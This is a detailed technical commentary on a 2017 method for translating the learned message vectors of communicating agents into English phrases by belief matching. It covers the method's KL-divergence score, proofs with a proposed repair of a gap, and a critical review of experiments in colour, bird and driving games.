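The translator can't just count what people say in each state, because most states never appear in the transcripts and many of the others appear only once. Andreas and colleagues call this problem sparsity and handle it by smoothing. They fit a model to the transcripts and use it to estimate what people would say in states with little or no data. This human speaker model has the same design as the stand-in for the agent, except that it outputs a probability for every phrase in the inventory instead of a vector. It is trained to make the phrases people used as probable as possible.

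This kind of model is called categorical because it treats every phrase as a separate label. It treats "going north" and "north" as no more alike than "going north" and "after you", so what it learns about one phrase doesn't carry over to a similar one. The translator also can't combine words into new phrases.

Synonyms needn't lower a phrase's score under belief matching. If in every state half the people who would have said "inside" say "in it" instead, both phrases get the score that "inside" had before, because the belief a phrase induces doesn't depend on how common the phrase is overall.

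Rare phrases are riskier because small probabilities take many transcripts to estimate well. The belief after "inside", for example, depends on the ratio between 0.2 and 0.02, and the 0.02 is the harder number to estimate. The inventory for the driving game includes any message that people sent at least four times. If a phrase is used equally often in all three states of the example, the chance that all four recorded uses come from "inside" is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. In a list of a few hundred such phrases, a few would look like perfect words for "inside" by accident, and a search for the lowest score is likely to find them. Smoothing reduces this risk because the model has to fit all the phrases with the same hidden layer, but it can't eliminate the risk.

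People's messages also depend on memory. "After you" is usually a response to something earlier, but the model's inputs include only the speaker's current position, orientation, goal and map.

### How common each phrase is

Another approximation concerns the overall frequency of the phrases. The logarithm in the KL divergence compares two beliefs, and Bayes' rule splits it into two parts:

log [β(z, x_b) / β(z′, x_b)] = log [p(z | x_a) / p(z′ | x_a)] + log [p(z′ | x_b) / p(z | x_b)].

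The first part compares how likely the two messages are in a given state. The second compares how common they are overall in this context and is the same for every speaker state. The researchers treat the corresponding term, log(p(z′) / p(z)), as a constant, which amounts to assuming that all phrases are equally common.

This can be harmless or serious, depending on how the program computes the beliefs. In the driving example, the first part alone averages −0.31 for "going" and 1.43 for "inside". Someone who used only that part would choose "going", the same mistake that direct translation makes. The second part adds 0.83 to the score for "going" and subtracts 1.43 from the score for "inside", giving totals of 0.52 and 0.004. The second part keeps the translator from penalizing a phrase for being rare.

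The program does not need to estimate the phrase's overall frequency separately. If it turns the message probabilities into beliefs that add up to one over the sampled states, as in the three-sample run above, that frequency cancels out, so assuming equal frequencies does not distort the divergences. Dividing the context weights by their total likewise cancels the frequency out of the average.

### Which belief comes first

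In the published score, the divergence's first argument is the belief from the original message and its second is the belief from the translation. Swapping them makes almost no difference in the driving example, where the reversed divergences are 0.57 for "going" and 0.004 for "inside". The order matters when a phrase is clearly vaguer or narrower than the message.

Suppose the agent's vector means that the car is approaching with probability 0.49, inside with probability 0.49 and clear with probability 0.02. Of two candidate phrases, the vague one leaves all three states equally likely, and the narrow one gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.94 and 0.01.

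| | Vague phrase | Narrow phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Original belief first | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Translation's belief first | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The published order, which puts the original belief first, gives the heaviest penalty to a phrase that nearly rules out a state the vector leaves open. Here that phrase is "approaching", so the translator chooses the vaguer "clear". The reverse order gives the heaviest penalty to a phrase that leaves open a state the vector nearly rules out. Here that phrase is "clear", so the translator chooses the narrower "approaching". A translator therefore tends to say too little with the published order and too much with the reverse order.

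For someone who wants to know what a car observed, saying too little is usually the safer mistake. The published order also suits agents that are more precise than people. When a vector makes the listener certain of one state, the divergence reduces to the logarithm of 1 over the probability that the phrase gives that state, so the translator picks the phrase that makes that state most probable. In the shapes game, it therefore translates "hexagon" as "many". In the reverse order, "many" and "few" would both have an infinite divergence from "hexagon", because each allows a shape that "hexagon" rules out, and the translator could not choose between them.

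Noise in the channel would make those divergences finite but dependent on very small probabilities. If a phrase gives probability 0.1 to a state that the vector makes 4.5 billion times less likely than the true one, that state alone adds about 2 to the reversed score. The choice of phrase would therefore depend heavily on how well the noise formula describes vectors far from the centre, where an imitation of the agent is least reliable.

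The released code leaves some doubt about which order the experiments used. In its README, Andreas and colleagues call the direct baseline "dot", presumably because it is a dot product, a sum of products over states. They call belief matching "rkl", which seems to stand for "reverse KL", though the README doesn't define it. Statisticians usually call a divergence "reverse" when the approximation comes first, which would put the phrase before the vector and contradict the published formula. But people use the word loosely, so the label alone doesn't show which order the experiments used. Anyone who reruns the evaluation can inspect the computed beliefs for both vectors and phrases in a web page, using a file the run saves.

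## What the method guarantees

The score q compares beliefs and ignores what the listener does with them, so a translator that minimizes it can reduce the players' reward, as it did with "hexagon" in the shapes game. Andreas and colleagues give two results. Proposition 1 bounds the loss of reward when q is small. Proposition 2 gives conditions under which the translator will find the people who talk about the same things as the agent, even if there are few of them. The published proof of Proposition 1 has a gap, but a small change to the weights in q closes it.

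### Proposition 1

The proposition covers a game with one message and one action. The speaker observes x_a and sends z. The listener observes x_b and takes an action u, and both players get a reward r(x_a, x_b, u) between 0 and 1. A rational listener takes the action with the highest expected reward given its belief:

U(z, x_b) = the u that maximizes Σ p(x_a | z, x_b) · r(x_a, x_b, u).

Now compare two rational listeners. The agent's partner knows the agent's language and receives z. The English listener receives only the translation, z′, and believes what it would believe if a person had said z′. If q(z, z′) is at most D for every message and its translation, then

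expected reward of the English listener ≥ expected reward of the partner − √(2D).

The derivation starts from Pinsker's inequality, which turns a KL divergence into a limit on total variation distance. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, a tutorial from 2019, lists it among several such relations. Write β for the belief after z in some context, β′ for the belief after z′, and δ for the total variation distance between them. Then

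D_KL(β ‖ β′) ≥ 2δ².

The score q is an average of these divergences over contexts, so D is at least twice the average of δ². By Jensen's inequality, the average of a squared quantity is never less than the square of its average. Therefore

D ≥ 2 · (average δ)², or average δ ≤ √(D/2).

The rest of the argument concerns actions. Let u be the partner's action after z, and u′ the English listener's action after z′. For any fixed action, the expected reward under β and the expected reward under β′ differ by at most δ, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. In any one context, this gives

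E_β r(u) ≤ E_β′ r(u) + δ ≤ E_β′ r(u′) + δ ≤ E_β r(u′) + 2δ.

The first step replaces the correct belief with the translated one, β′. The second holds because the English listener, who believes β′, chose u′ over u. The third returns to the correct belief, which determines the reward the listener actually receives. Translation therefore lowers the listener's reward by at most 2δ in each context, and by at most 2 × √(D/2) = √(2D) on average.

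Only the English listener has to be rational for the bound to hold. The partner's action u can be anything, so the bound holds even if the partner uses its messages badly.

### The bound in numbers

If D is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2, a fifth of the range of rewards. Halving that limit to 0.1 requires a D four times smaller, 0.005. At D = 0.5 the limit reaches 1, the largest possible loss, so from there on the bound guarantees nothing. In the earlier driving example, "inside" scored 0.004, which limits the loss to about 0.09, while "going" scored 0.52, which is too high for any guarantee.

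When D is small, the worst-case loss is close to the bound. Suppose the speaker is in one of two states, and the listener earns 1 for naming the right one. Given the agent's message, the first state is 60% likely. Given the translation, the two states are equally likely, so D is 0.02. The agent's partner names the first state and is right 60% of the time. An English listener who names the second state is right 40% of the time and so loses 0.2, about the most the bound allows.

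"Hexagon" and "many" have a divergence D of log 2, or about 0.69, so the bound √(2D) is about 1.18. This is too loose to rule out the failure in the shapes game, where a listener who guesses at even odds loses half the reward whenever the target is a hexagon. A better proof could not rule it out either, because the worst possible loss, calculated directly, is about 0.9 at D = 0.5 and reaches 1 at exactly D = log 2. For example, a listener who hears "many" and always pulls "small" loses the whole reward on hexagons.

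The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, δ ≤ √(1 − exp(−D_KL)), like some others, is tighter than Pinsker's when the divergence is large, but it doesn't improve the guarantee here. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) includes it and remarks that Pinsker's inequality is vacuous from a divergence of 2, whereas the Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1 for any finite divergence. The possible loss is 2δ, so a bound on δ is useful here only if it is below one half, and in that range Pinsker's inequality is tighter.

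The proposition requires every translation to score at most D, but it also holds if D is the average score over messages, weighted by how often the agent sends them, because Jensen's inequality works across messages as well as contexts. A bad translation of a rare message then has less effect on the bound. In the shapes game, this average is 0.46 because "square" translates perfectly. The bound falls to 0.96, which is still far above the actual average loss of one third.

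A high score doesn't imply a large loss, either, because it may come from one unlikely state that hardly affects the reward. Suppose a phrase rules out a state to which the agent's message gives a probability of 1%, but otherwise induces the same belief. The divergence is infinite, yet δ is only 0.01 and the listener can lose at most 0.02. The 2019 tutorial also gives a partial converse. If the second belief gives every state a probability of at least η, the divergence is at most 2δ²/η, which is 0.02 when η and δ are both 0.01.

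### A gap in the proof

The proof averages over contexts with three different sets of weights. The first half bounds the average of δ under the weights from q, which are p(x_b | z, z′). The second half averages rewards under p(x_b), then switches to p(x_b | z) in the last line, where it applies the bound from the first half as if the weights were the same.

They can differ greatly. q gives more weight to contexts in which the agent would send z and a person in the same state would say z′. But the English listener has to act whenever the agent sends z, including in states where no person would say z′. A counterexample original to this reference shows what can happen.

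A car is waiting on the north or south arm of one of two junctions. All four positions are equally likely, and the listener can see which junction the car is at. The agent sends z whenever the car is on the north arm. People say "by the church" when the car is next to a church, which is on the north arm at the first junction and on the south arm at the second.

Only one of the four states, the north arm of the first junction, can produce both z and "by the church", so it gets all the weight in q. In that state, both messages lead the listener to believe that the car is on the north arm, so the divergence is zero and q = 0. By Proposition 1, the translation then causes no loss of reward.

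When the car is on the north arm of the second junction, the agent sends z, the translator outputs "by the church", and the listener is certain that the car is on the south arm. If the reward is 1 for naming the correct arm, the listener earns 1/2 on average, the same as by guessing, while the partner earns 1.

This holds even if people sometimes say "by the church" in the wrong place. Suppose they say it with probability 0.9 on the arm with the church and 0.001 on the other arm. Suppose they also use a plainer phrase, "north arm", with probability 0.05 when it is true and 0.005 when it is false.

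| | "By the church" | "North arm" |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from z at the first junction | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| Divergence from z at the second junction | 6.80 | 0.095 |
| Score with the published weights | 0.009 | 0.095 |
| Score with the weights p(x_b \| z) | 3.40 | 0.095 |
| Listener's average reward after z | 1/2 | 1 |

With the published weights, "by the church" has the best score by a wide margin. Its score of 0.009 should limit the loss to 0.13, but the actual loss is 0.5. The sampling algorithm weights its samples by the same product, p(z | x_a) · p(z′ | x_a), so it would tend to make the same choice. Andreas repeated both the weights and the proof in the 2018 thesis.

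The gap disappears if the listener has no context of its own, because there is nothing to average over. This is the case in the shapes game and in the driving examples where the listener sees nothing. The weights matter in a reference game with many possible pairs of images and in the full driving game.

### Closing the gap

The simplest repair is to weight each context by how likely it is when the agent sends z:

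q*(z, z′) = Σ p(x_b | z) · D_KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b)).

These are the contexts in which the English listener will hear the translation. The listener's loss after z is an average with these weights, so the steps from Pinsker's inequality to √(2D) hold. Averaging over the agent's messages then gives the proposition as stated. In the junction example, q* for "by the church" is infinite if people never say it on the wrong arm, and 3.40 with the smoothed probabilities. Either way, the translator chooses "north arm".

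The repaired score also fits Andreas and colleagues' verbal description of q as how often z′ induces the same belief as z "in contexts where z is likely to be used". That condition involves only z, whereas their formula also requires people to be likely to say z′.

The repair changes one line of Algorithm 1 to w̃[i] ← p(z | x_a[i]). The weights are then the same for every phrase, so a phrase can no longer score well just because people seldom say it in the situations where it would mislead.

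The repaired score has the guarantee, but it may need more transcripts to work well. The published weights reduce the influence of situations in which people seldom say the phrase, which are also the ones where the model of human speech has the least data. The repaired score counts them in full. If the model underestimates how often people say "north arm" at the second junction when it is true, that one error could give a good phrase a very high score.

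### Proposition 2: finding a rare strategy

People playing the same game don't all communicate the same information. Some drivers might say where they are on the map, while others say how far they are from the junction. Andreas and colleagues wanted some assurance that the translator would find the agent's strategy among people's strategies if at least one person used it.

Proposition 2 assumes that no phrase occurs in more than one human strategy. It also assumes that one strategy matches the agent's exactly, with q = 0, and that all phrases from the other strategies score above zero. The translator then uses only phrases from the matching strategy, because it picks the phrase with the lowest score. The exact-match condition is most sensibly read as requiring each vector to have at least one exact match in that strategy. Taken literally, the published wording requires every phrase in the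 strategy to match every vector, which would make all of the phrases synonyms.

The paper's example of absolute and relative coordinates shows why a phrase's rarity doesn't matter. Suppose a car is equally likely to be in the northern or southern half of the map, and equally likely to be close to the junction or far from it. The agent has one vector for "north" and another for "south". Nine in ten drivers use relative coordinates and say "close" or "far", while one in ten uses absolute coordinates and says "north" or "south".

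In the states where the agent sends its northern vector, people say "close" 45% of the time, "far" 45% and "north" 10%. Direct translation therefore picks "close" or "far", neither of which distinguishes north from south. Belief matching picks "north", because it leads the listener to the same belief as the vector does, that the state is certainly north and equally likely to be close or far. "Close" rules out half the states that the vector leaves open, so its divergence is infinite.

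The result would be the same if only one driver in a thousand said "north", because the belief a phrase induces doesn't depend on how common the phrase is overall. But the share of drivers who use absolute coordinates has to be the same in every state. If drivers used absolute coordinates only when they were far from the junction, a listener who heard "north" would also infer that the driver was far away, and the phrase would no longer match the vector exactly.

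Disjointness matters for the same reason. Suppose the other nine drivers in ten also said "north" but meant their heading, and that headings were equally common in both halves. A listener who heard "north" would give the northern half a probability of only 0.55, because most drivers who said it would mean their heading. Andreas and colleagues think that disjoint strategies arise naturally in many games, for example when some speakers distinguish colours by lightness and others by hue. They also allow a weaker condition, under which a phrase can belong to different strategies in different states. The translator may then recover a mixture of human strategies instead of a single one.

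The guarantee doesn't hold for an approximate match, because a phrase with a positive score can lose to one with a lower score. Suppose the drivers who use absolute coordinates name the wrong half 5% of the time. "North" then gives the northern half a probability of 0.95, and its score rises from zero to 0.05. On a map where most northern squares are far from the junction, "far" might score 0.03 and win. The translator could then render one vector as "far" and the other as "south", and a reader would conclude that the agent sometimes reports distance and sometimes position. To be safe, the worst score among the matching strategy's chosen phrases has to be lower than the best score from any other strategy.

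The 2017 agents never meet the exact condition, because noise in their channel gives every vector some probability in every state, and a fitted model of human speech will not reproduce the resulting beliefs exactly. With the published weights, q = 0 does not prove that two messages match, since "by the church" also scored zero. With the repaired weights, a score of zero means that the vector and the phrase induce the same belief in every context where the agent sends the vector.

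### What the idealised game leaves out

Andreas and colleagues present both propositions as intuition about simplified games, and test real agents separately. Their assumption about listeners is the easiest to defend for neural networks. It requires only that the listener do its best with a given speaker, however badly that speaker communicates, so they call it a weak notion of rationality. They expect any flexible model trained by gradient descent to come close to satisfying it.

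The guarantee assumes a rational listener, and when a message is translated from neuralese to English, that listener is a person. A low q guarantees nothing for a driver who brakes after every message, whatever it says. A driver who falls slightly short of the best action only loosens the bound. If the expected reward of the listener's choice is always within 0.05 of the highest possible under the listener's belief, the bound becomes √(2D) + 0.05.

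In the other direction, from English to the network's vectors, the network is the listener, and training doesn't guarantee that it responds optimally. *Emergent Communication* (2022) splits the speaker's loss in Lewis signalling games into two parts. One depends on how ambiguous the messages are. The other disappears only when the listener is optimal, and until then the speaker also has to help the listener towards its optimum. Training with an imperfect listener therefore encourages the speaker to accommodate it. Translation chooses vectors to match the beliefs behind English phrases, without accommodating the listener, so the network may respond to them less well than to its usual partner's messages.

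The proposition also assumes that the computed beliefs are exact, but the network that stands in for the agent has no access to the agent's memory. If the resulting belief differs from the correct one by an average total variation distance of 0.05, the bound on the loss rises by 0.1. An error of the same size in the model of human speech adds another 0.1. The reward in the idealised game depends only on the two current observations, so the proposition doesn't cover messages that are useful for what they convey about earlier steps.

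Wrong beliefs do much more damage over several turns. *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification* (McAllester and Singh, 2013) studies a single agent that sees only part of its world and replaces its exact beliefs with simpler ones to save computation. The paper uses Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities in the same way as the 2017 proof, but here a wrong belief distorts, at each step, both the agent's estimate of the immediate reward and its prediction of what it will observe next. The errors in prediction carry over into every later estimate.

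Suppose the average divergence between the exact and simplified beliefs is at most D at every step. Apart from a term for imperfect planning, their bound on the loss is then

3 · R_max · √(2D) / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward in one step and γ is the factor that discounts a reward for each step of delay. With the 2017 agents' γ of 0.9, this comes to 300 · R_max · √(2D), while the total discounted reward can't exceed 10 · R_max. The bound therefore says something only if D is below about 0.0006, compared with 0.5 in the one-message game.

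Keeping the divergence that low at every step is also hard, because an agent builds each belief on the one before. McAllester and Singh get a bound that doesn't grow with time by assuming that the world mixes quickly, meaning that the same action taken from any two states has some chance of leading to the same next state. The driving game doesn't meet this condition, because two cars at opposite ends of the grid can't reach the same square in one step. Without mixing, their bound grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken. For teams whose members have different observations, *Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a bound that depends on the approximation errors and the number of steps remaining.

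Poupart and Boutilier (2013), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, doubt that such bounds are much use in practice, because the bounds allow for the worst effect an error in belief could have on decisions. In their example, one machine stamps two parts, and a fault in the machine tends to spoil both. Suppose the fault is present half the time and always spoils both parts. Someone who treats the parts as independent has a belief that diverges from the correct one by log 2, the same amount by which "many" diverges from "hexagon". But if each part needs a separate decision, this person loses nothing, since each part is still faulty with probability one half. In other problems, ignoring even a very weak dependence can lead to bad decisions.

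Poupart and Boutilier therefore judge an approximate belief by how much reward an agent should expect to lose by acting on it. A translator that did the same would lose less reward, but it would be using the behaviour test and would again translate "hexagon" as "few".

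## Tests in colour, bird and driving games

Andreas and colleagues tested belief matching on trained agents in the colour, bird and driving games. In all three, they measured whether a listener who got only the translation could tell which situation the speaker was in. In the driving game, they also measured how well an agent drove when it received its partner's messages through the translator.

### Where the human language came from

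Belief matching needs a record of what people say in each state of the game. The driving game was the only one of the three for which that record came from people playing it.

The colour words come from an online survey by Randall Munroe, the XKCD cartoonist, in which participants saw a square of colour and typed a description of it. The 2017 experiments used the same cleaned-up version of the survey, with 2,176,417 answers, as *Learning to Generate Compositional Color Descriptions* (Monroe, Goodman and Potts, 2016). The phrase inventory consisted of all individual words that appeared at least five times, so the translator could offer "olive" but not "olive green". The agents received each colour as three numbers, which gave its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow.

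The photographs come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection. The 2017 paper cites the original 2010 edition. *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), extended it to 11,788 images of 200 kinds of bird, roughly twice as many per kind. The English comes from Scott Reed and colleagues, who collected ten one-sentence descriptions of each photograph for *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-grained Visual Descriptions* (2016). They asked workers for at least ten words about the bird's appearance and told them to leave out the background, any action and the species name. Andreas and colleagues kept only the 50 most frequent bigrams (two-word sequences), such as "black wings", and treated each pairing of a bigram with a photograph as an example of human speech. For each photograph, the agents received 256 numbers from a network already trained to classify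 images, rather than the photograph itself.

For the driving game, the researchers hired pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid each player $0.25 per game. They told players to drive a red car onto a red square in thick fog that hid the other car. At each step a player could move forward or back, turn left or right, or wait. Players had to send at least one message per game, and each message could be one to three words long. The workers played 382 games on five road layouts, each an 8-by-8 grid, and exchanged more than 2,000 messages. The researchers held out 100 games for testing and fitted their models to the other 282.

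The 282 driving games contain perhaps 1,500 messages, while the colour survey's training set contains about 1.5 million descriptions.

They also differ in whether the speaker had anyone to talk to. Someone who types "green" under a single square isn't trying to tell it apart from another colour. For *Colors in Context*, Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) paired people online, showed both players three colours and had one describe a target to the other. They collected 53,365 messages from 948 games. Speakers used 1.7 words on average when the three colours were far apart and 3.3 when all three were close. Superlatives such as "the bluest one" rose from 2.2 to 16.7 per 100 messages, and "not" rose from 2.8 to 12.9. Some speakers used different basic colour words for the same target because the other two colours had changed.

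The XKCD survey contains none of this behaviour, and neither do the bird descriptions, because their writers were not comparing two birds. The 2017 colour and bird tests therefore translated between agents who were playing a game and people who weren't. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026), a study of how agents name colours, trains its networks on the live games instead.

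### The state-guessing test

The main test turns every game into a choice between two states. When an agent speaks and the listener reads English, it works as follows:

1. An agent in some state sends a vector.
2. The translator replaces the vector with a phrase.
3. The listener sees the phrase and two states, one of which is the speaker's, and picks one.
4. The score is the share of correct picks, so a listener who guesses blindly gets 0.5.

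For colours and birds, the test is the reference game itself. For driving, the two candidates are whole situations, each with its own position, orientation, goal and map.

Step 3 used a model human instead of a person, because Andreas and colleagues wanted an automatic measure that others could easily rerun, as is usual in machine translation. The model human is a simple regression model, fitted to the human data, that scores how well a sentence goes with a state. Given two states, it picks the one with the higher score. It treats a sentence as a bag of words, ignoring their order, so it can't distinguish "left to top" from "top to left".

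In the other direction, the translator picks a vector for a message that a real person wrote. The researchers' model of the agent then predicts the state from that vector.

The researchers compared belief matching with two baselines. The random baseline picks among the messages seen in training with equal probability. The direct baseline is the direct translation described in the earlier sections. To estimate it, the researchers took training states that had human phrases and sampled the vectors an agent sent in those states.

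Andreas and colleagues report that the model human matched real people's judgements 83% of the time on colours, 77% on birds and 77% on driving, and say this gives them confidence in it as a substitute. But these figures are identical to the model human's scores in the guessing test when it reads people's own words. The two sets of figures are probably the same measurement, since the colour and bird data contain descriptions by speakers but no guesses by listeners.

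If so, the percentages measure how often the model human worked out what a person was describing, not how often a human listener would have made the same choice. Two listeners who are each right 83% of the time might agree on every case, or on only 66% of cases if they are never wrong on the same one.

### The scores

The last two columns show the same tests without a translator, first between two agents and then in English. In the English column, the listener is the model human in the guessing test and a real driver in the completion row. Reward and completion come from the second driving test, in which an agent receives messages from a recording of a person.

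| Test | Random | Direct | Belief | Agents only | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Colours, person to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Birds, agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Birds, person to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Driving, agent to model human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
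| Driving, person to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Driving, average reward | 1.35 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.93 | – |
| Driving, completion rate | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Belief matching beats direct translation in all six guessing tests, which is good evidence that it is the better method for this purpose. If the two methods were equally good and the tests were independent, belief matching would win all six one time in 64. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because the tests aren't independent. Each game uses the same agents and the same model of human speech in both directions.

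In the reference games, belief matching helps most when translating into English. It adds 0.14 for colours and 0.18 for birds in that direction, but only 0.03 and 0.05 when translating from English into the agents' vectors. This is probably because English has many common, broad words, which direct translation favours. For example, "green" is the most common word for many colours that "olive" would pick out better. Trained agents have little reason to send a vector that tells the listener almost nothing, so the most frequent vector is less likely to be a bad translation.

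Translation into vectors also starts from less information. A survey participant's "green" fits many colours, and no vector can restore the detail the participant left out. This may explain why even belief matching scores only 0.73 and 0.60 in this direction.

### The colour score that beats people's own

The model human picks the right colour 86% of the time when given belief-matching translations of the agents' messages, compared with 83% when given people's own colour words. Andreas and colleagues conclude that the agents have found a more effective strategy than the people in the dataset, and that translation preserves it.

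This is plausible, but the comparison favours the agents. An agent sees both colours before it chooses a vector, so it can send one message for a green beside a blue and another for the same green beside a paler green. The people in the survey saw one colour and had no second colour to rule out, so the agents may have outscored people who weren't playing the game. In the live games that Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues recorded, human listeners picked the target out of three colours 97% of the time when the colours were far apart, 90% when one of the other two was close to the target and 83% when all three were close together. Those speakers could write as much as they liked, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 2017 ones, but 0.83 on two colours still seems well below what people can do.

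The score may also reflect the test's design, because the translator chooses words with a model of how people name colours and the model human interprets them with one fitted to the same kind of data. The translator therefore tends to pick words that such a model interprets well. Real people are less predictable. The best model in Monroe and colleagues' study of the survey predicted a participant's exact description only 40% of the time.

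Consistency alone could produce the difference, as a calculation with partly invented numbers shows. If the model human picks the right colour 92% of the time after the most typical description and 77% after any other, and people give the typical description 40% of the time, the model human scores 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.77 = 0.83. With a translator that gave the typical description 60% of the time, the score would be 0.86, even if the agents' vectors were no more informative than people's words.

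Mistakes shared by the translator and the model human would also raise the score. If both wrongly learned that people use some rare word mainly for dark colours, the translator would use the word that way and the model human would respond to it accordingly. The test would count this as a success, even though a real person might choose the other colour.

Showing the translations to real people would distinguish between these explanations. If people also picked the right colour more often from the agents' translated messages than from other people's words, that would support Andreas and colleagues' reading. Lazaridou and colleagues had run a similar check on their own agents.

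### What the translations look like

The 2017 paper and talk show the best-scoring phrases for several messages. Each row below lists the translations of one message, best first.

| Game | Translations |
|---|---|
| Colours | magenta, hot, rose, violet, purple |
| Colours | olive, puke, pea, grey, brown |
| Colours | pinkish, grey, dull, pale, light |
| Birds | large bird, black wings, black crown |
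| Birds | small brown, light brown, dark brown |
| Driving | at goal, done, left to top |
| Driving | going in intersection, proceed, going |
| Driving | you first, following, going down |

The colour lists are coherent, and some of their words are quite specific. A second message gave the same five words as the first row, with "rose" and "violet" swapped, so the agents seem to send similar messages for similar colours. "Hot", "puke" and "pea" look strange because the inventory contains only single words, and these presumably come from names such as "hot pink", "puke green" and "pea green". The model human has learned which colours people use these words for, so it can interpret "hot" as magenta, but a person who read "hot" alone might well think of red.

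Andreas and colleagues conclude from the bird translations that the agents seem to tell birds apart by coarse attributes such as size and colour. The translations are consistent with this, but they could hardly have supported any other conclusion, because all 50 phrases come from sentences about visible features, and their writers had to leave out the species. The agents' input came from a network trained for classification, so a vector might well carry information about the kind of bird. If a vector meant "some sort of gull", its translation would have to be a phrase about what gulls look like, and "large bird" might be the closest one available.

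The driving lists are more mixed. "At goal" and "done" mean nearly the same thing, but "left to top" seems to describe a route, and "you first" is a proposal rather than a description of the speaker's position. Belief matching can still use "you first" because people say it in some situations more than in others. But the translation shows only that the agent sent the vector in states like those in which people give way, not that the agent was giving way.

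### Why driving is harder

Even without translation, the agents understand each other less well in the driving game. An agent that receives another agent's vector picks the right state 85% of the time, compared with 100% for colours and 95% for birds. In a reference game, the only useful thing to send is the identity of the target. But a driver can help the other driver by sending "proceed" or "you first", which reveals little about the speaker's location and so scores poorly on a test of whether the listener can identify that location.

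When agents send messages to the model human, translation by belief matching keeps 72% of the agents' own scoring lead over chance in the colour game, 56% in the bird game and only 20% in the driving game.

Some of the loss probably comes from having few human messages, which makes it hard to estimate how people use rarer phrases. Some may also come from the score's approximations, which ignore everything that happened earlier in the game.

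People and agents also have more freedom in what they talk about. They can report a position, a direction, a plan or a request, and they need not choose the same one. That mismatch should hurt direct translation most, and it scores 0.45 whether translating from agents to people or the reverse. This is slightly worse than chance, since a translator that always chose the same uninformative phrase would score about 0.5. Direct translation could be misleading the listener, or the difference could be noise from a small sample.

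### Driving with a recorded partner

The guessing test doesn't show whether translated messages are useful in the game, so Andreas and colleagues also took recorded human games and had an agent drive one of the two cars. The other car repeats the recorded person's moves, and the translator turns that person's messages into vectors for the agent. The recording can't react to anything the agent does or sends. An earlier draft, partly reproduced in their talk slides, called this partner a "deaf" model human.

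The agent's average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with direct translation and 1.35 with random messages, compared with 1.93 for two agents that share a code. Belief matching therefore achieved about a third of the improvement that a shared code gives over random messages, and direct translation achieved about a quarter.

The completion rate is 0.67 for both methods. The caption beside these results says belief matching has a greater success rate than the baselines, but this is true only of the random baseline. The main text more accurately says that completion rates stay roughly the same. The higher reward must therefore come from something other than finishing more games, but the paper doesn't break the reward down.

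Even random messages give a completion rate of 0.64, and two agents with a perfectly shared code reach only 0.71. The outcome of most games apparently depends little on the messages, so the completion rate was unlikely to reveal much about a translator. If the researchers replayed each of the 100 held-out games once, the difference between random messages and belief matching is three games. The paper doesn't include a run in which the agent received no messages, which would have helped to show how much communication matters here.

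Another problem is that the recorded car cannot react to the agent. Suppose the person in the original game wrote "you first", waited three steps while the other driver crossed, and then drove on. In the replay, the agent may get a perfect translation but take four steps to cross. The recorded car still drives on after three, and the two may collide. The agent can also succeed with a bad translation if the recorded car happens to stay out of its way.

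This test did not include translation from vectors into English, because the recorded person couldn't read anything. The 2017 experiments never measured how a person acts after reading a translation.

The tests also did not include a translator that matches behaviour, so it is unknown how large the trade-off between reward and true beliefs is in the driving game.

### How precise the scores are

The paper reports no error bars, and it doesn't say how many test questions each score is based on or whether the researchers trained more than one set of agents. These omissions matter little for large differences such as 0.57 against 0.75, but they do matter for driving.

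The 100 held-out games should contain roughly 500 human messages. If the test used each message once and the messages were independent, a score near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.02, and belief matching's score of 0.61 from person to agent would be about five standard errors above chance. With one question per game, the standard error would be 0.05, and 0.61 would be only about two standard errors above chance. Messages from the same game resemble one another, so the actual standard error is probably between these two values. The score of 0.57 from agent to person is weaker evidence in any of these cases.

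A result from one pair of agents may not hold for another, because pairs trained from different random settings may invent different codes, and some codes may be easier to translate than others. More test questions wouldn't remove this uncertainty. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, trained agents five times on each of four image games. They translated messages from several of these runs and found that translation quality on a set of images in one run didn't correlate with quality on the same images in another.

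### Why two candidates make an easy test

A vague translation can score very well when the listener has only two states to choose from. Suppose there are 100 equally likely states and a phrase fits ten of them, including the right one. If the other candidate is a random wrong state, the phrase usually rules it out, and the listener is right about 95% of the time. A listener choosing among all 100 states would be right 10% of the time. An engineer reading a transcript to find out where a car was faces something closer to the choice among 100.

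Levy and colleagues measured how the number of candidate images affects agents that use their own code. Their agents were right 94% to 97% of the time when choosing between two images, but only 71% to 80% of the time when choosing among ten. They did worst when all ten images showed the same kind of object, such as giraffes.

With the 2017 colour translations, the model human picks the wrong colour 14% of the time when there is one alternative. If there were nine alternatives, each with an independent 14% chance of looking better than the target, the model human would be right only 0.86⁹, or 26%, of the time. This rough estimate is probably too low. The same calculation predicts 75% accuracy with ten images for the agents of Levy and colleagues that scored 97% with two, and they actually scored 80%. Even so, choosing correctly between two colours 86% of the time falls far short of identifying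 a colour.

The difficulty of the test also depends on the second candidate. A random second colour is usually easy to rule out, while a similar one tests whether the translation keeps the fine distinctions in the agents' code. Monroe and colleagues separated easy pairs from hard ones in their live games, but the 2017 paper gives only one score per game.

### Replications and the nearest successor

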